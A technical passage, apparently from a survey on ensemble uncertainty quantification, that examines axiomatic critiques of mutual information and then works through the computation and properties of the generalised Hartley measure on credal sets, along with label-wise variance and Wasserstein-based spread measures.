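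Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023), including Wimmer herself, corrected Proposition 4 in a footnote to *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*. They wrote that the earlier claim "seems to be incorrect" and pointed to a proof in their appendix. Toure and Stephens (2026) still cite the proposition as true and present A3 as an advantage of their variance approximation over exact MI, but exact MI also satisfies A3. Proposition 1 of the earlier paper, that total uncertainty violates the strict version of A3, still holds. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction, so it stays the same when the predictions spread out around the same average.

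A3 also conflicts with A2. The even split between 0 and 1 is a mean-preserving spread of the uniform distribution, because moving each probability to 0 or 1, with odds that preserve its average, turns the uniform distribution into the split. Strict A3 therefore requires the split to have more epistemic uncertainty than the uniform distribution, but A2 forbids this, so no measure can satisfy both. Under the weak version of A3, the two distributions would have to tie. Sale and colleagues call A2 hard to satisfy in general and "not without controversy". If a measure gives ignorance the highest score, moving predictions further apart can't always raise the score.

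### The same gap in a different place

Mutual information fails A5 because the same gap between members' predictions gives a higher value near 0 or 1. It is 0.029 bits when two members predict 0.4 and 0.6, but 0.108 bits when they predict 0.8 and 1.0.

Wimmer and colleagues compared uniform distributions on two intervals of equal length, 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.45 to 0.85, and reported MI values of 0.04 and 0.08. The second value is too high. Integrating the entropy directly gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits, so the shift raises MI by about 11% rather than doubling it. MI still violates the requirement that a shift leave it unchanged, but by much less than in the published example.

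They also objected that, if location matters at all, the interval centred on 0.5 should arguably be the more uncertain one, since it has more weight near a coin toss, yet its MI is lower. Sale and colleagues add that A5 keeps a measure of knowledge separate from the aleatoric uncertainty that the knowledge implies.

A defence of MI has to explain why equal gaps in probability should count differently. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) do this in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* by measuring probabilities in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, which they consider the appropriate scale when KL divergence measures the disagreement. On that scale, the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 has a length of 1.69 and the interval from 0.45 to 0.85 has a length of 1.94. The interval from 0.8 to 1.0 is infinitely long, because a member that assigns probability 1.0 to one class rules out the other.

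Toure and Stephens go further and treat the violation as useful. A measure that satisfies A5 can't account for how rare a class is, and variance, which satisfies A5, almost vanishes for rare classes. In medicine the rare class is often the one that matters. This seems a good reason to reject A5 in some applications, though not in all. If the harm from an error depends on the absolute difference between two probabilities, a disagreement between 0.8 and 1.0 is no worse than one between 0.4 and 0.6, and MI exaggerates the first.

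### Can the two parts be added?

Wimmer and colleagues accept that the entropy decomposition is mathematically valid but doubt that total uncertainty should be the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part. Their Proposition 5 concerns ideal measures at the start of learning. Before a fair coin has been tossed, the learner knows nothing about its bias, so total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both have the same scale and maximum, the difference between them, which is the aleatoric part, is zero, even though the coin's true aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit.

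They infer that total minus epistemic uncertainty can at best be a lower bound on aleatoric uncertainty. As data accumulate, total uncertainty should fall towards the true aleatoric value while this difference rises towards it. Alternatively, the total could be allowed to be less than the sum of its parts, or the parts could be given different scales.

Entropy and MI avoid the contradiction because MI doesn't start at its maximum. With a uniform prior, the 1 bit of total uncertainty splits into 0.72 bits aleatoric and 0.28 bits epistemic. Proposition 5 therefore counts against MI only if one already accepts A2. Another objection, which doesn't depend on A2, is that the learner has no grounds for the figure of 0.72, because the coin's true aleatoric uncertainty could be anything from 0 to 1 bit. The ensemble members' mean entropy is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value, and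 it is least reliable when epistemic uncertainty is high.

Sale and colleagues answered in their 2024 paper with definitions based on loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction. Total uncertainty is the lowest expected loss a predictor can achieve given the second-order distribution. Aleatoric uncertainty is the loss it would still expect after learning the true probabilities, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference, so the two parts add up to the total by construction. With logarithmic loss, total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are the entropy of the average, the mean entropy and MI. However, all three are expectations under the learner's own beliefs, while Proposition 5 is about the true aleatoric uncertainty of the coin. The two papers don't contradict each other on this point, and under either account it is a mistake to read an aleatoric value of 0.72 as a fact about the coin.

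### What happened with less data and blurrier images

Wimmer and colleagues also tested the decomposition on image classifiers, averaging the scores over all test images and three runs. They used deep ensembles of ten networks. According to their supplement, each network had about 64 million parameters for CIFAR-10 and about 62,000 for the handwritten digits of MNIST. For comparison, they used a *Laplace approximation*, in which they trained one network, fitted a bell-shaped distribution around its weights and drew ten sets of weights from it.

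In one experiment they trained on between 1% and 100% of the available images. They expected total uncertainty and MI to start high and fall, and the aleatoric part to rise towards its true value, which doesn't depend on how much data the learner has seen. The results for the CIFAR-10 ensemble, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, were:

| Training images used | Total | Aleatoric (mean entropy) | Epistemic (MI) |
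|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| 2% | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The aleatoric part fell by a factor of almost 15. The photographs did not become less ambiguous, so most of the uncertainty measured as irreducible with 1% of the data was reducible. MI was also lower with 1% than with 2%, although less data means more epistemic uncertainty. This is probably because barely trained networks tend to give flat predictions, which are similar to each other.

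On MNIST, MI depended heavily on the learner. With 1% of the images, the deep ensemble had an MI of 0.02 and the Laplace approximation 0.77. The Laplace result, with almost no aleatoric uncertainty, is close to what Wimmer and colleagues expected of an ignorant learner. Both values came from the same formula, so some of the odd behaviour is due to deep ensembles and not to MI. Toure and Stephens similarly found that the way of approximating the posterior mattered at least as much as the choice of measure.

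In a second experiment, Wimmer and colleagues reduced the image resolution, down to about 3 by 3 pixels at the 10% setting. They expected the aleatoric part to rise and MI to rise somewhat too, because the boundaries between classes become harder to learn. For the MNIST ensemble, the aleatoric part rose from 0.005 at full resolution to 0.53 at 10%, while MI rose only from 0.003 to 0.012. They describe MI as basically constant and very low. This fits MNIST better than CIFAR-10, where the ensemble's MI rose from 0.07 to 0.11 and then dropped to 0.04 at the lowest resolution.

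The low MI on blurred digits is weak evidence against the measure. The networks still had the whole training set, and with so few pixels they may well have learned how often each pattern goes with each digit, in which case their agreement was justified. An experiment on tabular data, in which the researchers randomly reassigned up to three quarters of the labels, is also weak evidence. MI stayed very low for an ensemble of small neural networks, but label noise is aleatoric, and it isn't obvious that epistemic uncertainty should have gone up much. The experiment with less data is stronger evidence because its prediction about the aleatoric part doesn't depend on intuition about how hard a boundary is to learn.

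Wimmer and colleagues also trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on near-squares and random polygons. Near-squares are ambiguous, so the aleatoric part should rise. It did for the ensemble, but with the Laplace approximation most of the uncertainty was MI. Polygons belong to neither class, so MI should rise. It rose with both methods, but the aleatoric part also rose for the ensemble, while it barely rose with the Laplace approximation. Total uncertainty on the polygons was about five times as high with the Laplace approximation as with the ensemble.

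### Replies in defence of mutual information

Most defenders of MI accept the critics' numbers but question their requirements for a measure. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) starts from the decision that a prediction is used to make. Once a user has chosen a loss function, the uncertainty of a belief is the lowest loss the user can expect when acting on it. This is variance when the task is to guess a number under squared error, and entropy when the task is to report probabilities under logarithmic loss. On this view, users with different decisions should use different measures, so a single list of axioms for everyone makes little sense.

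They define reducible uncertainty as how much uncertainty would fall with unlimited new data. This depends on the loss, the learning method and how the new data are gathered. MI only estimates this reduction. For the untossed coin with a uniform prior, predictive entropy starts at 1 bit. If the coin is fair, entropy won't fall at all, and if it always lands heads, entropy will fall by the whole bit. MI is the average reduction over all possible biases, weighted by the learner's current beliefs, which comes to 0.28 bits. The estimate is sensible given those beliefs, but it can be far from the actual reduction.

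In Wimmer and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, going from 1% to 100% of the data reduced total uncertainty by 0.82, from 0.94 to 0.12, but MI at 1% was only 0.23. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that assuming all of the uncertainty was reducible would have been more accurate than using MI. They add that the experiment doesn't meet the assumptions under which MI is a proper estimate. This defence keeps MI as an expected information gain but gives up the claim that it measures how much an ensemble has left to learn.

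In simple models where exact calculation is possible, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that MI was closer to the information the next observation would give about the parameters than to the long-run fall in predictive entropy. Active learning typically looks only a short way ahead, so the information from the next observation is the relevant quantity, which helps to explain why MI can still be useful for choosing training data. In the active learning setups they studied, MI beat predictive entropy even though it tended to be the worse estimate of the long-run fall.

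Alamri and colleagues offer the most complete defence so far. They imagine drawing a label from a randomly chosen member and penalising it by the logarithm of its true probability, so that labels which are improbable in reality cost a lot. With $p$ for the true probabilities, the expected penalty is

$$D(\bar p\,\|\,p) + \mathrm{MI} + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

The last two terms are the usual epistemic and aleatoric parts. The first term is the ensemble's bias, which nobody can compute without knowing the true probabilities. If two members predict 0.4 and 0.6 and the true probability is 0.9, the bias is 0.74 bits and MI is 0.03. Replacing the logarithmic loss with squared error turns the middle term into variance, which satisfies A5. On this view, the axioms are requirements on the loss, and Wimmer and colleagues are objecting to logarithmic loss.

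That deals with A5 better than with A2. The derivation explains why the 0-or-1 case scores highest, since its candidates are as far from their average as possible, but not why that distance should matter to someone who wants to detect ignorance. It is also awkward for deep ensembles. MI appears as a separate term if the user will deploy one member without knowing which, but deep ensembles deploy the average of all members. The expected penalty is then the same, but the disagreement becomes part of the entropy of a single predictor, which people conventionally call aleatoric. Alamri and colleagues conclude that nothing in the formula makes MI epistemic.

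Researchers also disagree about whether epistemic uncertainty is the reducible kind. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) defines it as the uncertainty that experiments can reduce, and uses MI as the expected reduction. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that this definition is inconsistent with this measure, whichever axioms one accepts.

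The remaining reply is to question A2's assumption that a uniform distribution represents ignorance. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026), which proposes measures for predicting continuous quantities, drops the requirement that the maximum be at the uniform distribution and requires only that flatter and more spread-out distributions score higher. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, give two reasons for doubting the assumption. First, a distribution that is uniform on one scale may not be uniform on another. If every probability of heads is equally plausible, the probability of two heads in a row has even odds of being below 1/4, so ignorance about the first probability would imply a belief about the second. Second, uniform weights can also express knowledge. If a factory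 makes coins whose biases are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a buyer who knows this has the same second-order distribution as someone who has never heard of the factory. MI is 0.28 bits for both, and no other function of the distribution could distinguish them. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier therefore turn to credal sets, which need no weights.

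## Computing the generalised Hartley measure

The *generalised Hartley measure* (GH) is a score for credal sets. It depends on how far an ensemble's predictions reach, and not on how many members make each one. It grew out of a simpler measure that Ralph Hartley published in 1928 in a paper on the transmission of information. If all that someone knows is that the outcome belongs to a set $A$, the *Hartley measure* is the logarithm of the number of outcomes in that set:

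$$H(A) = \log_2 |A|.$$

A doctor who has narrowed a diagnosis to eight diseases has 3 bits of uncertainty by this measure, and a test that rules out six of them leaves 1 bit. She doesn't have to say how probable each disease is. The entropy would also be 3 bits, but only if she believed the eight diseases were equally probable.

Alfréd Rényi showed that the logarithm is the only function that satisfies a few conditions. Bronevich and Rozenberg (2021) list four in *Generalized Hartley Measures on Credal Sets*: the measure is zero only if one outcome is possible, it never falls when more outcomes become possible, renaming the outcomes doesn't change it, and the measure for the pair of answers to two separate questions is the sum of the measures for each.

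To prove this, let $f(n)$ be the measure for $n$ outcomes, and fix the unit with $f(2) = 1$. Five separate questions with three possible answers each have 3⁵ = 243 joint answers. That is between 2⁷ = 128 and 2⁸ = 256, so $5f(3)$ must be between 7 and 8, and $f(3)$ between 1.4 and 1.6. Adding more questions narrows the range around $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ as far as one likes, and the same argument works for any other number of outcomes.

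### Dividing the probability among sets of classes

Hartley's measure is of little use when applied directly to a neural network. The softmax function gives every class a positive probability, so no class is ruled out and the measure would be $\log_2 K$ at every input. Joaquín Abellán and Serafín Moral (2000) extended the measure to credal sets, which can express degrees of possibility.

Their extension divides one unit of probability into *masses* and assigns each mass to a set of classes. The mass on a single class is the probability that every distribution in the credal set gives to that class. The mass on a larger set has to go somewhere within that set, but the credal set leaves open which class gets it. GH is the sum of the masses, each multiplied by the Hartley measure of its set. For one input, the calculation has four steps:

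1. Choose the credal set, either the convex hull of the members' vectors or the interval set.
2. For every non-empty set of classes $A$, find the *lower probability* $\nu(A)$, the smallest probability that any distribution in the credal set gives to $A$.
3. Turn the lower probabilities into masses by *Möbius inversion*:
$$m(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} (-1)^{|A \setminus B|}\,\nu(B).$$
4. Add up $\mathrm{GH} = \sum_{A} m(A)\,\log_2|A|$.

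The formula in step 3 amounts to taking each set's lower probability and subtracting the masses of all the smaller sets inside it, working from small sets to large ones.

Step 2 is easy for the hull. As González-García and colleagues explain, the lower probability of $A$ is the smallest value that any member gives it, because a weighted average of the members can't go below the lowest of them. For the interval set, let $l_k$ and $u_k$ be the members' lowest and highest probabilities for class $k$. Then

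$$\nu(A) = \max\Big(\sum_{k \in A} l_k,\; 1 - \sum_{k \notin A} u_k\Big).$$

The classes in $A$ must get at least their own minimums, and also whatever probability the other classes can't absorb.

For the example with three members and three classes, the hull gives:

| Set of classes | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Lower probability | Mass | Mass × log₂ of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
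| {2} | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| {3} | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 3} | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| {2, 3} | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.317 |

GH is 0.417 bits. The masses add up to 1, which they always should, so this is a quick check on the code.

The masses also show where the members differ. Every member assigns at least 0.4 to class 1, 0.2 to class 2 and 0.1 to class 3. Another 0.1 can go to class 1 or class 3, and the remaining 0.2 can go to any class. Giving both of these masses to class 1 produces member 1's vector, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Giving both to class 3 produces member 3's, and giving 0.1 to class 1 and 0.2 to class 2 produces member 2's. Giving 0.1 to class 3 and 0.2 to class 2 produces (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the corner of the interval set that is outside the hull.

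This input has a mutual information (MI) of only 0.110 bits. MI and GH are both in bits and neither can exceed $\log_2 K$, but a threshold chosen for one does not work for the other.

### Two, three and four classes

With two classes, the only set with more than one class is {1, 2}. If the members' probabilities for class 1 range from $a$ to $b$, the lower probabilities are $a$ for class 1 and $1-b$ for class 2. The mass left for {1, 2} is $1 - a - (1-b) = b - a$, and $\log_2 2 = 1$, so GH is the width of the interval. With another logarithm base, GH is a fixed multiple of the width. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* therefore can't be right that, for two classes, the width has better properties and gives better results than GH as a score of epistemic uncertainty.

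With three classes, the hull and the interval set always have the same GH, even when the interval set is larger. The lower probability of two classes is 1 minus the highest probability of the third, so the lowest and highest values for each class determine everything, and both credal sets share these values. With $L$ for the sum of the three lowest values and $U$ for the sum of the three highest, the whole procedure reduces to

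$$\mathrm{GH} = 0.415\,(1 - L) + 0.585\,(U - 1).$$

In the example, $L = 0.7$ and $U = 1.5$, which gives 0.417 bits again.

The two can differ when there are four or more classes. Suppose one member predicts (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and another predicts (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5). Every weighted average of these gives classes 1 and 2 the same probability, and does the same for classes 3 and 4. The interval set allows each class any probability from 0 to 0.5, so it also contains vectors such as (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), which is far from every weighted average of the members.

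| Sets of classes | Hull: lower probability | Hull: mass | Interval set: lower probability | Interval set: mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each single class | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each of the other four pairs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Each set of three | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four classes | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| **GH (bits)** | | **0.83** | | **1.17** |

Papers use different credal sets, and not all of them say so prominently. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, take the minimum over ten trained models for every set of classes, so they use the hull. The 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues uses the interval set. With ten classes, these two credal sets could give different GH values for the same ensemble.

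The GH calculation uses the members' own vectors directly, so it doesn't require finding the hull's corners, and both credal sets need a lower probability for every set of classes. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025) defend the interval set in *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification* by arguing that computing the hull's corners is impractical with many classes, but this isn't a reason to prefer the interval set for GH. A better argument for it is caution, because with only five members, a pattern such as "classes 1 and 2 are always equally probable" may be an accident of the random seeds. The argument for the hull is that it adds nothing to what the members predicted.

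The negative masses in the table are correct, so masses aren't probabilities in general, although many descriptions suggest that they are. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker, 2022) defines them as numbers between 0 and 1, and Wang and colleagues call GH an expected value. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) points out that masses can be negative. This can happen with as few as three classes. For example, the members (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) leave a mass of −0.5 on the full set. GH itself is never negative. Code that sets negative masses to zero will return 4 bits for the four-class hull, twice the possible maximum.

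### Which properties GH has

The literature on credal sets judges measures by axioms, much as Wimmer and colleagues did for second-order distributions. GH meets the following:

| Property | What it means for an ensemble |
|---|---|
| Range | GH is between 0 and $\log_2 K$, and it is $\log_2 K$ if the credal set is the whole simplex. |
| Continuity | A small change in a member's probabilities changes GH only slightly. |
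| Monotonicity | If one credal set contains another, its GH is at least as high. |
| Zero for a single distribution | GH is zero if all members give the same vector, and only then. |
| Additivity | Under certain kinds of independence, GH for two questions together is the sum of GH for each. |

The range and monotonicity matter most for a measure of ignorance. Someone who can't exclude any probability vector gets the maximum score, and excluding some never raises it. MI behaves differently. For five members that give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, MI is 0.26 bits and GH is 0.8 bits. If three members switch to 0 and two to 1, MI rises to 0.97 bits but GH only to 1. But GH can't distinguish someone who has no idea about a probability from someone who knows that it is either 0 or 1. Both get 1 bit, because the credal set includes every probability between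 the extremes.

Because GH is monotone, adding a member to the ensemble never lowers it, so one badly trained network can determine the score. If half of an ensemble's members predict 0.99 and half predict 0.01, GH is 0.98 bits and MI is 0.92 bits. If four of five members predict 0.99 and the fifth predicts 0.01, GH is still 0.98 bits, but MI is only 0.65 bits.

GH is zero when the credal set contains a single distribution. An older list of axioms instead requires a measure to equal Shannon entropy in that case, which makes sense for total uncertainty. For epistemic uncertainty, Hüllermeier and colleagues consider zero the coherent value, because a single distribution leaves no doubt about the probabilities.

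Unlike MI, GH also has Wimmer and colleagues' property A5, which means it doesn't change if all the members' vectors shift by the same amounts. The shift changes each set's lower probability by the sum of the shifts of its classes. Möbius inversion assigns this change entirely to single classes, which have weight $\log_2 1 = 0$ in GH. Two members at 0.4 and 0.6 have a GH of 0.2 bits, as do two members at 0.8 and 1.0. Whether this is an advantage depends, as before, on how much a gap near 0 or 1 matters in the application.

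Bronevich and Rozenberg prove two forms of additivity. In one, we know only a list of possible answers to the first question, and the total GH is the Hartley measure of that list plus the GH of the second question. In the other, we know the exact probabilities of broad groups. For example, if an image shows an animal with probability 0.7 and a vehicle with probability 0.3, GH is 0.7 times the GH among animals plus 0.3 times the GH among vehicles.

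GH is not always *subadditive*, although Chau and colleagues (2025) also claim that it is. Subadditivity requires that the GH of a pair never exceed the sum of the two separate values. Bronevich and Rozenberg's counterexample is equivalent to the four-class hull. Take two coins, each known to be fair, that either always match or always differ, but nobody knows which. The four joint outcomes have a GH of 0.83 bits, but each coin alone has a GH of zero. This failure seems harmless, and perhaps even desirable, because the ignorance is entirely about how the coins are linked. It also hardly matters for an ordinary classifier, which predicts only one label. Hüllermeier and colleagues and González-García and colleagues both regard axioms about joint questions as less relevant in that case.

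Rényi's conditions single out the Hartley measure, but no comparable result singles out GH for credal sets in general. Bronevich and Rozenberg compare three extensions, all of which agree with Hartley's measure when the credal set contains every distribution over some set of outcomes. Abellán and Moral's version gives 0.83 bits for the four-class hull. Another takes the highest GH of any credal set that fits inside the given one and has no negative masses, and it gives zero. The last is the logarithm of the largest number of distributions in the credal set such that no two of them give positive probability to the same outcome. It gives 1 bit. None of the three has all the properties they examine. They suspect that Abellán and Moral's version is at its best when the lower probabilities satisfy a condition called *2-monotonicity*:

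$$\nu(A \cup B) + \nu(A \cap B) \ge \nu(A) + \nu(B).$$

Interval sets always satisfy this inequality, but hulls may not. The four-class hull violates it for $A$ = {1, 3} and $B$ = {1, 4}, where the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 1. This modestly favours using the interval set with GH.

### Subtracting GH from the maximum entropy

GH covers only epistemic uncertainty, and many users want an aleatoric score to go with it. Researchers on credal sets have long distinguished *non-specificity* from *conflict*, terms that Hüllermeier and Waegeman trace to Yager (1983) and equate with epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. GH measures non-specificity. As Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, recount, nobody had found an equally well-founded extension of Shannon entropy to measure conflict. Abellán, Klir and Moral (2006) therefore worked backwards. They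 took the highest entropy of any distribution in the credal set, $S^*$, as the total uncertainty, subtracted GH, and called the remainder the generalised Shannon entropy:

$$S^* = \mathrm{GH} + (S^* - \mathrm{GH}).$$

In the three-member example, the highest entropy in the hull is 1.553 bits, so the remainder is 1.136 bits.

Hüllermeier and colleagues object that this remainder has no clear meaning. GH measures imprecision about a probability vector, whereas entropy measures the randomness of an outcome, and they see no reason to expect that the two can be added or subtracted. Complete ignorance is also a problem here, as in Wimmer and colleagues' example of the untossed coin. If the credal set is the whole simplex, both $S^*$ and GH are $\log_2 K$, so the aleatoric part is zero, which can be at most a lower bound on the aleatoric uncertainty.

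Small examples suggest that the remainder is worse than that. In the three-member example, the remainder of 1.136 bits is below the lowest entropy in the hull, which is member 1's 1.157 bits. If two members give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, $S^*$ is 1 bit, GH is 0.4 and the remainder is 0.6, although no distribution between the two has an entropy below 0.88 bits. Both remainders are still valid lower bounds on the entropy of the distributions in the hull. For the four-class hull, however, $S^*$ is 2 bits and the remainder is 1.17, which is not a lower bound because each member has an entropy of only 1 bit.

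The remainder can even be negative. Bronevich and Rozenberg construct a case with 100 classes in which the only constraint is that class 1 must be at least as probable as the last 64 classes combined. Half of the mass is on the first 36 classes and half on all 100, so GH is $\log_2 60$, or 5.91 bits, which exceeds the highest entropy of $\log_2 51$, or 5.67 bits. An ensemble would need 100 members in unusual positions to produce this credal set, so it is unlikely to arise in practice, but it rules out the split as a general definition.

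Part of the trouble is that $S^*$ reaches its maximum as soon as the credal set contains the uniform distribution, and from then on every increase in GH reduces the remainder by the same amount. George Klir defended such splits by requiring good properties only of the total and allowing the two parts to complement each other. Hüllermeier and colleagues prefer to drop the sum. They would report aleatoric uncertainty as a range, from the lowest to the highest entropy in the credal set, and epistemic uncertainty separately, either as GH or as the *entropy difference*, the width of that range. This seems better for an ensemble, since using GH as a score does not require subtracting it from $S^*$.

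### The cost of 2^K sets

K classes have $2^K$ subsets, which is 1,024 for 10 classes, about a million for 20 and about 10³⁰ for 100. The number of ensemble members affects the amount of computation much less, because each extra member adds only one sum per subset.

The calculation is still practical with ten classes, and the credal wrapper paper by Wang and colleagues reports GH for ensembles trained on CIFAR-10. A faster Möbius inversion also helps. It starts with the table of lower probabilities and goes through the classes one at a time. For each set that contains the current class, it subtracts the current value of the same set without that class. After the last class, the table contains the masses. Ten classes need 5,120 subtractions, compared with 59,049 terms when the formula is evaluated separately for every set. The results are identical, but the table still has $2^K$ entries, so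 at 30 classes it takes up more than 8 gigabytes for a single input.

With 100 classes, computing GH over all $2^{100}$ sets is infeasible. Wang and colleagues reduce the number of classes to a chosen number J. They rank the classes by a single probability vector that lies the same fraction of the way between the lower and upper bound for every class, then keep the top J − 1 classes and merge the rest into one. They developed this method to speed up the search for the highest and lowest entropy, but it would also reduce the number of sets needed for GH from $2^K$ to $2^J$, where K is the original number of classes.

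Merging discards all disagreement among the merged classes. If the three-member example keeps class 1 and merges the other two, the members give the merged class 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, and GH falls from 0.417 to 0.3 bits. Wang and colleagues tested the effect on their entropy difference, with ensembles of five networks trained on CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images:

| Classes after merging | Chance that an unfamiliar image scores higher than a familiar one | Time per image |
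|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78.8% | 7 ms |
| 20 | 80.2% | 11 ms |
| 100 (no merging) | 80.6% | 109 ms |

The loss is small overall, but merging down to a few classes made the uncertainty too low mainly for the unfamiliar images. This is probably because their probability is spread over many classes. GH would take little compute with ten classes, but 20 would already require a million sets per image, so a user would be closer to the top row than to the middle one.

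The formula printed in the paper for the merged class's bounds gives the range of the kept classes instead. In the three-member example it returns 0.4 to 0.7, which is class 1's own interval, when the merged class should have 0.3 to 0.6. Adding up each member's probabilities for the merged classes first avoids this error. Merging also doesn't always lower GH. It can't raise GH if all masses are non-negative, because no set gains classes, but it can if some are negative. For example, merging class 1 with class 2 and class 3 with class 4 in the four-class hull turns the members into (1, 0) and (0, 1), and GH rises from 0.83 to 1 bit. A merged GH is therefore an approximation that may be too low or too high.

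An exact shortcut exists for credal sets of a special shape. The conformal prediction paper by Chau and colleagues starts from a p-value for each label, which measures how well the label fits in with a set of held-out examples. It sets the largest p-value to 1 and builds a credal set in which the probability of any group of labels is at most the largest p-value in the group. The masses then fall only on the top label, the top two, the top three and so on. With the p-values sorted as $1 = \alpha_1 \ge \alpha_2 \ge \dots \ge \alpha_K$ and $\alpha_{K+1} = 0$,

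$$\mathrm{GH} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} (\alpha_j - \alpha_{j+1}) \log_2 j.$$

For p-values of 1, 0.4 and 0.1, this gives 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.585, or 0.459 bits, and the calculation takes almost no time even for a thousand classes. However, the credal set comes from p-values rather than the members' predictions. Chau and colleagues interpret its GH as a summary of total uncertainty, so it doesn't replace the GH of an ensemble's hull.

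For an ensemble with many classes, a cheap upper limit is available. In their 2025 paper, Chau and colleagues bound another measure, *maximum mean imprecision*, by enlarging the credal set until only the lowest probability of each single class constrains it. The same step works for GH. The enlarged set has mass $l_k$ on each class and all the remaining mass on the full set of classes, so by monotonicity

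$$\mathrm{GH} \le \Big(1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} l_k\Big)\log_2 K.$$

The three-member example has a limit of 0.475 bits, not far above the true value of 0.417. With many classes, the limit can be very loose. If two members are certain of different classes out of 100, GH is 1 bit and the limit is 6.64 bits. The limit also ignores the members' highest probabilities, so it can rank inputs differently from GH.

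## Other measures of the spread of predictions

MI gives the same gap between members' predictions a higher score near the edge of the simplex, and computing GH requires a lower probability for each of the $2^K$ sets of classes. Researchers have proposed several other measures that avoid one of these problems. Each ignores some information in the members' predictions, and which inputs it ranks too low depends on what it ignores.

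### Label-wise variance

Variance is the usual statistic for spread, but it needs numbers, and labels such as "cat" and "lorry" aren't numbers. Sale and colleagues get around this by scoring each class against the rest, as they do with entropy. Whether the label is class $k$ is a yes-or-no question with the answer 1 or 0, so it has a variance, which splits into two parts:

$$\bar p(k)\,(1-\bar p(k)) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(k)\,(1-p_m(k)) + \mathrm{Var}[p(k)].$$

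The left side is the total uncertainty about class $k$, the mean on the right is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the members' probabilities is the epistemic part. *Label-wise variance* is the sum of the epistemic parts over the classes. In the three-member example, the total of 0.604 splits into an aleatoric part of 0.560 and an epistemic part of 0.044, to which class 3 contributes the most (0.020). Sale and colleagues' first version of the measure weights the classes by importance, so a hospital could make disagreement about a dangerous disease count for more.

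Label-wise variance is the mean squared straight-line distance of the members from their average. It depends only on the gaps between the vectors, so two members at 0.8 and 1.0 score 0.02, the same as two at 0.4 and 0.6. Wang and colleagues describe the score as an approximation of the expected reduction in squared error, just as MI approximates the expected reduction in logarithmic loss.

The best-known defect of variance, which Toure and Stephens point out, is that it almost disappears for rare classes. Like MI, variance is also higher for conflict than for ignorance. If the predictions are uniform over the whole simplex, the label-wise variance is only $1/(K+1)$ of the value it reaches when each member is certain of one class and the members are divided evenly among the classes. That is 33% with two classes and 9% with ten, compared with 28% and 16% for MI. Switching from MI to variance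 therefore makes ignorance slightly easier to detect with two classes and harder with ten.

### The Wasserstein distance to a single prediction

An ensemble whose members all agree has no spread, so one can measure spread by how far an ensemble is from that state. In a separate paper, Sale and colleagues build uncertainty measures this way, using the *Wasserstein distance* from optimal transport. Each member's prediction is a point on the simplex with weight 1/M, and the score is the least work needed to move all the weight to a single point, where work is weight times distance.

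The distance between two probability vectors is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two vectors give to any set of classes. The score is then

$$\frac{1}{M}\,\min_{q}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|p_m(k)-q(k)|,$$

where $q$ can be any probability vector. With two classes, the best $q$ is the members' median. With more classes, the medians of the separate classes may not add up to 1. In the three-member example they are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, a total of 0.8, and the missing 0.2 has to go somewhere. Member 1's vector, member 2's vector and the average turn out to be equally good choices, and each gives a score of 0.167. The formula in Wang and colleagues omits the division by M and would give 0.5. The omission doesn't change how one ensemble ranks its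 inputs, but it makes scores from ensembles of different sizes incomparable.

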